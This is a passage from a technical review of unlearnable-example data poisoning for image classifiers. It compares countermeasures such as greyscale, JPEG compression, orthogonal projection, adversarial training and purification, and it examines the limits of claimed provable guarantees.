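Converting the images to greyscale makes error-minimizing noise harmless and greatly weakens synthetic noise, the kernel method and robust error-minimizing noise. Channel shuffling also helps against all four. These results suggest that their patterns lie largely in the differences between colours. In ordinary photographs the three colour values mostly rise and fall together, so a faint colour cast stands out, and noise optimized to be easy to learn may well end up as differences between colours. The adversarial poison and self-ensemble protection rely on features of a wrong class, which probably depend more on the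 shape and texture that greyscale keeps.

JPEG has almost the opposite pattern of success because it removes fine detail first. At quality 50, its standard brightness table rounds a block's average to steps of 2 levels and the finest pattern about six times as coarsely. Autoregressive noise depends on exact relations between neighbouring pixels, and even compression at quality 90 raised accuracy on it to 53.53%. Synthetic noise consists of flat squares 8 pixels wide, so much of it is in the block averages and survives quality 50. At quality 10, the block average is rounded to steps of 10 levels, more than the noise's whole budget of 8, and no noise in the results table holds accuracy below 74%.

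PIL resists the two countermeasures best. Its surrogate is a linear classifier trained on clean images, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the weights of such a classifier look like the classes. Noise built from these weights is probably coarse and visible in brightness as well as colour.

Both countermeasures take little computing, but greyscale lowers accuracy by about 3 points and JPEG at quality 10 by about 8. The trainer also has to pick the right one. Greyscale does nothing against self-ensemble protection, and the trainer can't detect this from accuracy on the perturbed images. A hundred clean labelled photographs are enough to choose, because accuracy measured on them has a standard error of at most 5 points, and the trainer needs to distinguish accuracies more like 10% and 80%.

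The poisoner can respond by including the compression step when computing the noise, as Fowl and colleagues did with crops and flips, and ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient, as an adaptive attack does. This should work against mild compression, but at quality 10 the noise budget leaves little room for changes that survive.

### Remove what a linear model finds

Noise shared by a whole class is easy to estimate from the poisoned images alone. Averaging 5,000 pictures of frogs shrinks the differences between them by a factor of about 70 and leaves the shared noise at full strength. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues turn this weakness into a countermeasure, orthogonal projection:

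1. Train a linear classifier on the perturbed images for 20 passes. For CIFAR-10 its weights form a table $W$ with 3,072 rows and ten columns, one column per class.
2. Factor $W$ into $QR$, where the columns of $Q$ have length 1, are at right angles to each other, and span the same directions as the columns of $W$.
3. Replace every image $x$ with $x - QQ^{\top}x$, which has no component left in any of those directions.
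4. Train an ordinary network on the result.

In case (c) of the first ship-and-frog example, the poisoned linear rule had weights of 2 and 200. Removing the direction given by those weights leaves almost exactly the first measurement, and a rule trained on what remains gets 97.7% of clean images right instead of about 65%.

The method takes little more computation than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 14.49% to 89.98% with class-wise error-minimizing noise and from 25.75% to 87.99% with synthetic noise. A ResNet-18 trained on projected clean images reached 90.16%. For One-Pixel Shortcut, the weights show exactly which pixel was altered in each class, and accuracy reached 87.94%.

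Projection fails when the linear classifier can't isolate the noise. Accuracy was 13.03% with autoregressive noise, 14.74% with the adversarial poison and 25.83% with robust error-minimizing noise. Sample-wise error-minimizing noise was in between at 65.17%. All but the autoregressive noise are linearly separable on their own, but the classifier is trained on them only as part of the images. The kernel method is an odd exception, because projection gave 82.21% even though a linear model fits those perturbed images badly. Training the linear classifier for longer often made the result worse, perhaps because it then picks up directions that belong to the objects.

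A poisoner can respond with sample-wise noise. The trainer loses one direction per class from the image data, which is negligible with ten classes and 3,072 values per image but could matter for small images with hundreds of classes.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training needs no extra data, but it multiplies the computation. The trainer adds a perturbation $a_i$ of its own to each poisoned image and solves

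$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|a_i\|_\infty \le r} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i + a_i, y_i)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the poisoner's noise, as before, and $r$ is the radius, the largest change the trainer allows. For each batch, the program runs PGD against the current network, then takes one training step on the resulting images. With the seven PGD steps that Liu and colleagues use, each batch takes about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

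Fowl and colleagues' poison also consists of adversarial examples with correct labels, but training on them ruins a network because the perturbations are fixed and the network can learn to rely on them. Adversarial training computes a new perturbation at every step to counter whatever the network currently relies on. If the network starts to use the poisoner's pattern, the next PGD run cancels that pattern.

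In case (c) of the first ship-and-frog example, the poisoner shifts the second measurement by 0.5, and clean accuracy depends heavily on the radius $r$. With $r = 0.5$, the trainer's perturbation can undo the whole shift, so the best linear rule gives the second measurement no weight and clean accuracy returns to 97.7%. With $r = 0.25$, half the shift remains, so the best linear rule weights the second measurement 57 times as heavily as the first, and clean accuracy is about 75%.

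### Why the radius limits the harm

Tao, Feng and colleagues made this argument general in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021), which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues summarize. They treat the poisoner as someone who picks the worst data within an "∞-Wasserstein ball" around the clean data, meaning any data one can reach by moving each image by no more than $\epsilon$. The core of the argument takes one line. If the radius $r$ is at least as large as the budget $\epsilon$, then $a_i = -\delta_i$ is one of the perturbations the trainer allows, and it restores the clean image. The maximum can't be smaller than the loss at that one point, so

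$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|a_i\|_\infty \le r} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i + a_i, y_i)$$

The left side is the loss on clean images the trainer has never seen. Adversarial training lowers the right side, which the trainer can estimate from the poisoned images alone. It doesn't matter how the poisoner computed the noise or which surrogate it used.

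The bound is useful only if training makes its right side small, which it often doesn't when the radius is large. PGD also only approximates the maximum, so the trainer may underestimate it. The inequality covers only the clean versions of the training images. Extending it to new images requires either the usual assumption that the network generalizes or a version of the argument for the whole distribution of images.

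The bound also doesn't cover noise outside the radius. One-Pixel Shortcut can change a single pixel by any amount, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reached only 11.77% accuracy on it with adversarial training at 8/255. Projection had raised accuracy on the same data to 87.94%.

Within the usual budget, the results agree well with the argument. These are Liu and colleagues' figures for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

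| Training images | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.31% | 86.41% | 80.59% | 60.15% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 87.04% | 85.91% | 80.21% | 62.53% |
| PIL | 78.15% | 83.36% | 79.25% | 58.23% |
| Class-targeted adversarial poison | 80.56% | 83.93% | 77.77% | 60.01% |
| Self-ensemble protection | 80.63% | 74.34% | 72.17% | 63.22% |
| Autoregressive noise | 71.07% | 73.11% | 71.72% | 64.29% |
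| Robust error-minimizing noise | 29.01% | 42.84% | 82.67% | 62.88% |

At a radius of 8/255, PIL lowers accuracy by 1.34 points compared with clean data. Self-ensemble protection and autoregressive noise still lower it by 8 to 9 points, the largest remaining drops at that radius. At 16/255, several perturbed sets give higher accuracy than clean data, so a difference of 3 or 4 points is weak evidence of a real effect.

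Liu and colleagues call the result for PIL a practical victory, because the trainer has to spend extra computation on adversarial training and still doesn't recover all the lost accuracy. This is partly right, since a trainer who would have reached 91.45% accuracy with clean data and ordinary training reaches 83.36% at best. But most of that gap comes from adversarial training itself, which lowers accuracy on clean data too. The network still learns from the photographs, so PIL fails an owner who wanted to prevent any learning.

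Adversarial training may work with a radius smaller than the poison's budget. Fu, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Robust Unlearnable Examples* that a radius of only 1/255 raised accuracy on the adversarial poison from 22.51% to 92.16%, compared with 93.74% for clean data at the same radius. Error-minimizing noise required a radius of 3/255, which gave 87.71%, compared with 90.90% for clean data. Small radii reduce accuracy only slightly, so a test should include them.

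### Noise made to withstand adversarial training

Fu and colleagues reply on the poisoner's behalf with robust error-minimizing noise. Ordinary error-minimizing noise makes the loss low at one point, the perturbed image, and adversarial training simply moves to a nearby point where the loss is high. They therefore look for noise around which the loss stays low in every direction:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \max_{\|a_i\|_\infty \le r} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i + a_i, y_i)$$

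To improve $\delta_i$ by one step, the program takes several random crops and flips of the image. For each one, it runs PGD to find the worst $a_i$, then holds that $a_i$ fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta_i$. It averages these gradients and moves $\delta_i$ down the average. The averaging reduced the accuracy of a network adversarially trained at 2/255 from 91.76% to 30.69%.

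All this makes the noise slow to generate. Liu and colleagues timed it at 54,460 seconds (about 15 hours) for CIFAR-10, 33 times as long as ordinary error-minimizing noise. Fu and colleagues used a noise budget of 8/255 and designed the noise for a radius of 4/255. Under adversarial training at 4/255, it held a ResNet-18 to 48.16% accuracy, compared with 88.62% for ordinary error-minimizing noise. DenseNet-121 still reached 81.48%, close to its 83.27% on clean data.

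Fu and colleagues point out that the poisoner's budget has to be larger than the trainer's radius. If it isn't, the worst-case $a_i$ can always cancel $\delta_i$, and the noise can't push the loss below its value on the clean image. Tao and colleagues make the same argument from the trainer's side. The poisoner is in a weak position because the trainer picks the radius after the poisoner has set the budget.

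Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used a radius of 8/255 and three PGD steps, and reached 87.07%, almost the same as their 87.16% on clean data. They attribute this to the changed training settings and call the noise brittle. The setting that mattered was very likely the radius, because in Liu and colleagues' table, accuracy on this noise rises from 42.84% to 82.67% when the radius goes from 4/255 to 8/255. A poisoner could double the noise budget to 16/255, but the noise would be easier to see. A trainer who matched that radius would lose accuracy, which falls to 60.15% even on clean data. However, the trainer doesn't need to match it, because JPEG compression at quality 80 raised accuracy to 79.92% without adversarial training.

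Protected images can also help a trainer who mixes them with clean ones. Fu and colleagues perturbed 80% of CIFAR-10 and used adversarial training at a radius of 4/255, the radius the noise was designed for. Training on the mixture gave 88.09% accuracy and training on the clean 20% alone gave 79.41%, so the protected images added almost 9 points.

In 2024, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, criticized the surrogate. They argue that because $a_i$ is smaller than $\delta_i$, Fu and colleagues' surrogate sees much the same images as in ordinary error-minimizing noise and never becomes robust. Their own method first finds noise that lowers the *ordinary* loss on the surrogate, then trains the surrogate adversarially on the result:

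$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \max_{\|a_i\|_\infty \le r} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i + a_i, y_i) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(p_k(x_i) - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2 \Big]$$

The last term, which is new, rewards a surrogate that only guesses on clean images. In it, $K$ is the number of classes and $p_k(x_i)$ is the probability that the surrogate gives class $k$ for the clean image $x_i$.

At a radius of 4/255, a ResNet-18 trained on images with this noise reached 23.12% accuracy, compared with 48.16% for Fu and colleagues' noise. On 100 ImageNet classes, the figures were 31.64% and 41.66%. The noise is clearly stronger, but the diagnosis is less convincing because Fu and colleagues' algorithm also trains its surrogate on adversarially perturbed images. The methods differ in how they find $\delta_i$ and whether they include the penalty, and much of the improvement may come from the penalty.

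The choice of surrogate also matters. When Fang and colleagues replaced the ResNet-18 with a VGG-16, the average accuracy of five networks trained on the noised images was 64.33% instead of 34.26%. In their main experiments, the trainer's radius never exceeds 4/255, half the noise budget. The decisive objection to the earlier noise therefore applies here too, and they explicitly accept that the radius should be smaller than the budget.

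### Train on the hardest augmentation

Adversarial training looks for the worst case in a small box around each image, but a trainer can look among a set of image transformations instead. UEraser, which Qin, Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes several randomly altered versions of each picture and trains only on the one with the highest loss. It uses three operations that distort brightness, geometry and colour much more than a change of 8 levels would. The pictures still show frogs, but the distortions usually damage the poisoner's pattern.

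In October 2026, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, tried to find better transformations automatically. They train a surrogate on the poisoned images until it relies fully on the noise, then freeze it. Next they search among up to 18 operations, such as shearing, blurring and inverting bright pixels, for combinations $T_\phi$ that raise the surrogate's loss:

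$$\min_{\phi} \; -L(w, T_\phi(x), y) + \lambda_1 \big\| h(T_\phi(x)) - h(x) \big\|^2 + \lambda_2 \big\| T_\phi(x) - x \big\|^2$$

The surrogate's parameters are $w$, and $h$ computes the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet. The two penalties stop the search from destroying the picture. During the search, each stage blends the results of all the operations with adjustable weights, so the program can follow a gradient towards the best mix.

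They compared this search with UEraser and with a random choice among the same operations, using the same training schedule for all three. They found the policy using error-minimizing noise, with a ResNet-18 as the target.

| Training images | Gradient search | Random choice | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise | 80.00% | 77.29% | 83.88% |
| Self-ensemble protection | 78.06% | 70.76% | 89.74% |
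| DeepConfuse | 70.34% | 90.44% | 89.66% |
| Kernel method | 54.95% | 80.28% | 90.21% |
| Autoregressive noise | 22.10% | 48.01% | 89.36% |

(The figures for the adversarial poison repeat those for error-minimizing noise exactly in the first two columns, which may be a copying error, so the table leaves them out.)

Dang and colleagues stress that the gradient search beats random choice by 2.71 points on the noise used in the search. They found a similar gain when they repeated the search on the kernel method's noise. But UEraser, which uses three fixed operations and no search, does better in both cases and far better on noise the search hadn't seen. A trainer usually doesn't know which noise the images contain, so UEraser is a good first choice.

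Training on the hardest of several altered versions of each image seems to be the important step. When Dang and colleagues trained in the ordinary way with the transformations they had found, clean accuracy stayed near 25%. The networks learned only when the researchers used UEraser's rule of keeping the hardest version for the first 50 of 200 passes. This rule adds computation because the trainer must make several altered versions of every image for a quarter of a long training run. The order of the operations also matters, and a poor order lowered UEraser's accuracy from 83.88% to 69.24%.

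A poisoner who knows the list of operations could build noise that withstands them. Dang and colleagues argue that the search would then favor any operations the poisoner had overlooked. They haven't tested this, and the weak results on unfamiliar noise suggest that the search would have to be rerun to adapt.

### Clean the images with a generative model

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures by removing a little of the noise at a time. To purify a poisoned image, the trainer adds random noise to it and lets the model remove that noise. Random noise with a standard deviation of 30 levels, for example, largely masks a perturbation of 8, and the model fills in what a normal picture would look like. The noise may also erase details of the original, so the trainer has to add enough to mask the perturbation without losing too much detail. Purifying each image also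 requires running a large network many times.

*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists diffusion purification among the countermeasures that defeat existing noise confined to a pixel budget. Purification needs a diffusion model trained on suitable clean pictures. If those pictures show the same classes, the test should include a control classifier trained only on them.

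BridgePure, a more specialized purifier, assumes that the trainer has both clean and perturbed versions of some pictures. A model can learn from these pairs how to turn perturbed pictures into clean ones, without relying on an estimate of what normal pictures look like. If the protection tool is public, the trainer can easily make as many pairs as it wants by running the tool on its own photographs. A poisoner who relies on a secret key or secret class patterns is better protected, but only until someone leaks the originals of a few protected images.

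### Start from a pretrained network

Few people train an image classifier from random weights if they can download one that is already trained. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, updating all their parameters, and found that the noise from most earlier methods lost much of its effect. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where fine-tuning on clean images gave 84.10% accuracy.

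| Noise | Random starting weights | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Synthetic | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Game-based | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| BAIT (their own) | 10.18% | 14.40% |

A pretrained network already has features that separate a frog from a ship, so it may need to change less to learn their correct labels than to learn the noise. Replacing the pretrained layers one by one with random ones steadily lowered accuracy, which supports this explanation. The result also makes pretraining a more likely reason for the weak effects that Hapuarachchi and Xiong found.

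The two columns don't come from one controlled run, since the first column's figures for error-minimizing and synthetic noise are identical to those their creators had reported. The score of 84.10% is also modest for clean CIFAR-10, about 7 points below what Liu and colleagues got when training from random weights. Li and colleagues used a low learning rate of 0.001. A higher rate might help the model learn more from clean images, but perhaps also more from the noise. Converting images to greyscale is still the better countermeasure against error-minimizing noise.

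Computing the old noise on a pretrained surrogate hardly helps the poisoner. Error-minimizing noise made that way still left 59.84%. Li and colleagues propose BAIT, which trains the noise to overrule the picture:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \sum L\big(\theta(\delta), \, x^{i} + \delta^{j}, \, y^{j}\big), \qquad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum L\big(\theta, \, x^{i} + \delta^{i}, \, y^{i}\big), \qquad i \neq j$$

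The superscripts are classes. On the right, the surrogate trains on images with their own class's noise, as a trainer's model would. On the left, the poisoner adds the noise of class $j$ to a picture of class $i$ and adjusts the noise until the surrogate classifies the picture as $j$. This turns the earlier swap test into an objective. Instead of solving the right-hand problem, the poisoner looks one training step ahead, much as in DeepConfuse. Its targets are first the most plausible wrong class according to the surrogate, then random ones, and finally the least plausible. With the first stage alone, accuracy was 23.68%.

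BAIT kept a pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy below 28% under JPEG compression at every quality from 90 to 20, but accuracy rose to 68.08% at quality 10. BAIT also withstood CutMix, Cutout, which blanks out part of the image, and MixUp, which blends two images. These are the only countermeasures in the main BAIT experiments, and none uses knowledge of how BAIT works. That is a serious gap because BAIT's noise is class-wise. The obvious countermeasures to test are averaging the images of a class, orthogonal projection, and using a single leaked original.

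### Noise in pixels and in colour

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced DUNE, a method designed to resist several of these countermeasures at once. One part of DUNE's noise is close to Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted attack, but is computed against several pretrained networks together. The other part shifts the red, green and blue values of the whole picture by three fixed amounts, which are the same for every image in a class. These shifts have no useful gradient in their set-up, so Wang and colleagues find the amounts with particle swarm optimization, in which many trial solutions move towards the best found so far.

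Compression should remove fine patterns but leave a colour shift alone, and a purifier built to remove grainy noise should also miss the shift. Wang and colleagues tested DUNE against seven countermeasures and report that average accuracy was lower than with 12 earlier kinds of noise, apparently by 14.95 to 50.82 points. Unlike Li and colleagues, they also designed two countermeasures for a trainer who knows that the noise has a pixel part and a colour part, and report that DUNE remained effective on four networks.

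Tests against an informed trainer are what this field most needs, though it is better if somebody other than the poisoner designs them. One simple candidate is to subtract from each picture its own average red, green and blue. If $c$ is the colour shift, then

$$(x + c) - \mathrm{mean}(x + c) = x - \mathrm{mean}(x)$$

and the shift is gone, except where it pushed values past 0 or 255. The classifier loses the average colour of the picture, which it can mostly do without. What remains is an adversarial poison within an ordinary pixel budget, and JPEG and small-radius adversarial training have worked well against those.

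### A minimum set of tests

Anyone who calls a dataset unlearnable should report the *highest* clean accuracy over at least the following tests, next to the accuracy that the same procedure reaches when trained on clean data. Each test exposes weaknesses in noise that looks strong in some other test.

| Countermeasure | Noise that needs it |
|---|---|
| Greyscale | Error-minimizing noise: 89.15%, but 55.12% with JPEG at quality 50 |
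| JPEG at several qualities from 90 down to 10 | Self-ensemble protection: 87.08% at quality 30, but 9.61% in greyscale |
| Orthogonal projection | One-Pixel Shortcut: 87.94%, but 11.77% with adversarial training |
| Adversarial training at radii from 1/255 up to the full budget | Robust error-minimizing noise: 82.67% at 8/255, but 42.84% at 4/255 |
| UEraser | Autoregressive noise: 89.36%, but 13.03% with projection |
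| Fine-tuning a pretrained network | Robust error-minimizing noise: 74.46%, but 25.83% with projection |

The poisoner should also run one attack designed for the poisoning method by someone who has its code and can make pairs of clean and perturbed images. If the poisoned images will end up among clean ones, the tests should also include a model trained on such a mixture and a control trained on only its clean images, since Fu and colleagues' noise was much weaker in mixtures.

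None of the eight kinds of noise that Liu and colleagues compared comes close to preventing a trainer from learning. A trainer who can choose only among greyscale, JPEG compression and adversarial training can still reach at least 82.52% accuracy against each of them.

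## Check which guarantees can be proved

The tests so far can show that a trainer succeeds, but even a hundred failed attempts don't prove that the next one will fail. A certificate is a proof that specifies what may vary and bounds the result for everything in that range. Such proofs exist for test-time attacks on a trained classifier, but a certificate for an unlearnable dataset has to cover classifiers that nobody has trained yet. Two papers offer "provable" guarantees for such datasets, but both prove less than the word suggests.

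### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a new one, $g$. To label an image $x$, $g$ adds random noise to many copies of it, lets $f$ label each copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise in every colour value is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved, $g$ gives the same answer for $x$ and for $x + \delta$ whenever

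$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability that $f$ gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, $p_B$ is the probability of the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$. In practice, $p_B$ is set to $1 - p_A$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

Of all two-class classifiers $f$ that label a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies "frog", the most vulnerable to a shift $\delta$ has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. The shift lowers its share of "frog" labels to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Because this is the worst case, the proof holds for every such $f$, whatever its architecture or training.

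Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and $f$ labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture "frog". Then $p_A$ is at least 0.989 with 99.9% confidence, so the certified radius is $0.25 \times 2.29 = 0.57$. A change of that size, spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 values, shifts each value by 2.6 brightness levels. The usual budget of 8 levels per value allows changes with an $L_2$ size of up to 1.74, about three times the certified radius.

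More noise can give a larger certified radius but makes pictures harder to recognize. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$ labelled 67% of the test pictures correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, it labelled 44% correctly, and 12% correctly with a certified radius of at least 3.

The certificate applies to $g$, not to $f$, and it doesn't guarantee that "frog" is the correct answer. Within the radius, it covers every perturbation, including those from attacks not yet invented. An unlucky sample of noisy copies can still make the certificate wrong, but Cohen and colleagues limit that chance to 0.1% per image.

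### Certified learnability

*Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, applies the same argument to a network's parameters. The aim is to bound a dataset's "true learnability", the highest clean accuracy of any parameters that a learning algorithm might select. A maximum over all possible parameters would be uninformative about the dataset, because it would include the network that clean training produces, which has 94.90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper therefore restricts the parameters to a set around a surrogate.

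The poisoner trains a surrogate with parameters $\hat\theta$ on the perturbed images, adds normal noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter, and measures the noisy network's clean test accuracy, $A(\hat\theta + \varepsilon)$. The accuracy that a share $q$ of such noisy networks do not exceed is

$$h_q(\hat\theta) = \inf\big\{ t : \Pr[A(\hat\theta + \varepsilon) \le t] \ge q \big\}$$

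The theorem covers noisy networks centred on a different point, $\hat\theta + v$, as long as the shift $v$ has length at most $\eta$:

$$h_q(\hat\theta + v) \;\le\; h_{\bar q}(\hat\theta), \qquad \bar q = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \eta/\sigma\big)$$

The right side is the certified $(q, \eta)$-learnability. A network drawn at random around any centre within $\eta$ of the surrogate has clean accuracy at or below this value with probability at least $q$.

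Wang and colleagues use $q = 0.9$. For $\eta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.8$, $\bar q$ is 0.994, so the poisoner has to estimate the 99.4th percentile of the noisy networks' accuracy. Wang and colleagues sample 1,000 noisy networks, sort their accuracies, and move up the list until they are 99% confident that the value is above that percentile. Here, the certificate is one of the two highest accuracies in the sample. The procedure gives no certificate once $\eta$ exceeds about $1.3\sigma$, because 1,000 samples are then too few.

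A poisoner who lacks the trainer's test set can use other images from the same source and add a margin for sampling error. With 5,000 images, the formula gives a margin of about 3.5 percentage points, although Wang and colleagues state 5.

### Surrogates that tolerate noise

If adding noise to the surrogate's parameters reduces its accuracy to chance, the bound will be low for any dataset. A good surrogate should therefore give a high bound. Wang and colleagues train theirs with random weight perturbation, adding noise to the parameters during training and minimizing the average loss over many noisy copies. They raise the noise's standard deviation in steps of 0.05 to 0.25.

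To make provably unlearnable examples, they include the noisy copies in the error-minimizing objective:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta_j\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{U}\sum_{i=1}^{U} L(\theta + \varepsilon_i, \, x_j + \delta_j, \, y_j)$$

The perturbed image has to be easy for all $U$ noisy copies of the classifier to classify, so the perturbation can't depend on one exact set of weights. The main version uses ten copies for each perturbation update, and generating the perturbations takes about 40 hours on one graphics card. The noise is class-wise because training with sample-wise noise did not converge well. This makes it vulnerable if even one original image leaks.

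Wang and colleagues add a constant to most of their published bounds so that all the surrogates in a comparison appear to have the same accuracy before noise. This helps to compare how far random noise can improve each surrogate, but the shifted number is no longer the bound that the theorem gives. For error-minimizing noise at $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\eta = 0.3$, random weight perturbation appears to raise the bound from 10.27% to 15.75%, but without the shift the increase is from 14.99% to 15.75%.

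The next table compares measured accuracies with the CIFAR-10 bounds for $\sigma = 0.8$ and $\eta = 1$, with the shift removed from the bounds. "Ordinary training" means training a ResNet-18 on the perturbed images.

| Noise | Bound as published | Bound without the shift | Ordinary training | MixUp | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provably unlearnable examples | 13.43% | 13.43% | 10.62% | 24.66% | 85.03% |
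| Error-minimizing | 14.33% | 13.39% | 11.89% | 17.79% | 85.06% |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 13.65% | 13.93% | 12.95% | 32.99% | 10.45% |

Without the shift, the new noise has no advantage over error-minimizing noise at this setting. For all three, accuracy stays below the bound with ordinary training but exceeds it with MixUp. Adversarial training on the provably unlearnable examples gives 85.03% accuracy, about the same as the 84.97% on clean images.

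### Why trained networks fall outside the certificate

None of this contradicts the theorem, which covers networks with random noise in their parameters. In randomized smoothing, the person who wants the guarantee adds the noise and deploys the majority vote that the proof describes. A trainer has no reason to add noise to trained parameters, so the proof does not cover the network they deploy.

The noise is also very large. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ almost always moves the network a distance close to $0.25 \times \sqrt{11{,}000{,}000} \approx 829$. The permitted shift $\eta$ is at most 0.3 at this noise level. In practice, the certified set is a thin shell centred on the surrogate but far from it, and the surrogate isn't a typical member of the set. Wang and colleagues' own figures imply this. Their error-minimizing surrogate, trained without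 weight noise, scores 14.68% on clean images, which is higher than its certified upper bound of 13.74% at $\sigma = 0.8$ and $\eta = 1$, without the shift.

To check whether the certificate covers a trainer's network, Wang and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s on the same images from different random starting points. The differences between corresponding parameters had a standard deviation of 0.01, so two such networks are a distance of about 33 apart. They conclude that the certified set can cover networks from separate runs. However, the theorem guarantees only that at least 90% of random draws from a normal distribution stay below the bound. A network that gradient descent has chosen for its low loss is not a random draw, so the guarantee does not apply to it, even though the distribution gives every region some probability and no network is strictly outside the set.

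Their recovery attack shows that small parameter changes can restore much of a poisoned network's accuracy. They fine-tuned poisoned CIFAR-10 networks on a clean fifth of the training set while limiting how far the parameters could move. Accuracy rose from 11.62% to 72.37% for a network trained normally on the provably unlearnable examples, and from 11.89% to 78.55% for one trained on error-minimizing noise. Most of the gain came within a distance of 1. When they fine-tuned the first network on the test images themselves to find the best parameters nearby, it reached 99.55%. No proof can therefore guarantee low accuracy for *every* network within the distances they searched, in the way that randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for every perturbation within a certain distance.

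The attack is more useful as a test than as a strategy for trainers. Huang and colleagues got 84.30% accuracy by training from scratch on a clean fifth of CIFAR-10, so a trainer with that many clean images would do better to discard the poisoned network and start again. Wang and colleagues consider a participant in joint training who must avoid suspicious changes to their parameters.

As a control to help interpret all these bounds, a poisoner could train a surrogate on *clean* images with the same random weight perturbation and certify it in the same way. If its bound were also near 14%, the certificate would mostly measure the damage from the weight perturbation. Wang and colleagues' tables don't include this control.

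In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues list a wider certified set and a tighter bound as goals for later work. Two of them also co-wrote a more critical 2026 survey, *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues). It warns that certified learnability may greatly underestimate the accuracy a trainer can achieve, and that nobody knows how to steer training into the certified set without controlling the training.

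### Raising the Bayes error

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, try to limit all classifiers at once. The Bayes error is the error rate of an ideal classifier that knows the exact probability of every class for every image:

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\, 1 - \max_c \, p(c \mid x) \,\big]$$

In the first ship-and-frog example, an image with $x_1 = 0.5$ is a ship with probability 88%, so even the ideal classifier misclassifies 12% of such images. Over all images, the Bayes error is 2.3%.

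Nobody knows these probabilities for photographs, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them from neighbouring images. For each image $x_i$, the estimated probability of class $c$ is

$$\hat p(c \mid x_i) = \frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\; y_j = c} s(x_j, x_i)}{\sum_{j \ne i} s(x_j, x_i)}$$

where the similarity $s$ shrinks with distance. For photographs, they measure the distance between features from a ResNet-18. They then take gradient steps on all the images within the usual budget, so that images of different classes become neighbours. On CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 5.65% to 24.53%.

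The main theorem says that with small enough steps, the *estimate* does not fall. It doesn't say how much the estimate rises, and a poisoner could get the same assurance by computing it before and after. (The proof also relies on a smoothly changing gradient, which the objective lacks wherever two classes tie for the highest probability.)

According to a second theorem, the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of images $n$ grows. But the theorem's error bound contains a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n w^d}$, where $w$ is the width of the similarity function and $d$ is the number of features. With 512 features and a width of 0.5, $n$ would need to be about $10^{154}$ just to bring $n w^d$ up to 1. The theorem also assumes independent samples, but the method moves the images in response to one another.

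A high Bayes error in one network's features limits the accuracy only of classifiers that use those features. Computing features can discard information about the class but can't add any, so the Bayes error of the pixels may be much lower, and a trainer's network can learn other features.

Even a perfect estimate of the perturbed data's Bayes error would only bound accuracy on perturbed images, while an availability attack has to lower accuracy on clean ones. A higher Bayes error is neither sufficient nor necessary for a successful poison. In case (a) of the ship-and-frog example, the Bayes error of the training data rises from 2.3% to 30.9%, but clean accuracy stays at 97.7%. In case (c), the Bayes error of the training data is nearly zero, but clean accuracy falls to about 65%.

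### Whether the proof survives clean data

Zhang and colleagues extend their theorem to mixtures of clean and perturbed images by fixing some of the perturbations at zero. Adjusting the remaining images still doesn't lower the estimated Bayes error of the whole set. But the poisoner's objective includes the clean images in the mixture, so the result doesn't cover clean images that the trainer adds later, nor does it bound clean accuracy. No proof could guarantee that every trainer scores below the clean-only control, since a trainer who recognizes the perturbed images can discard them.

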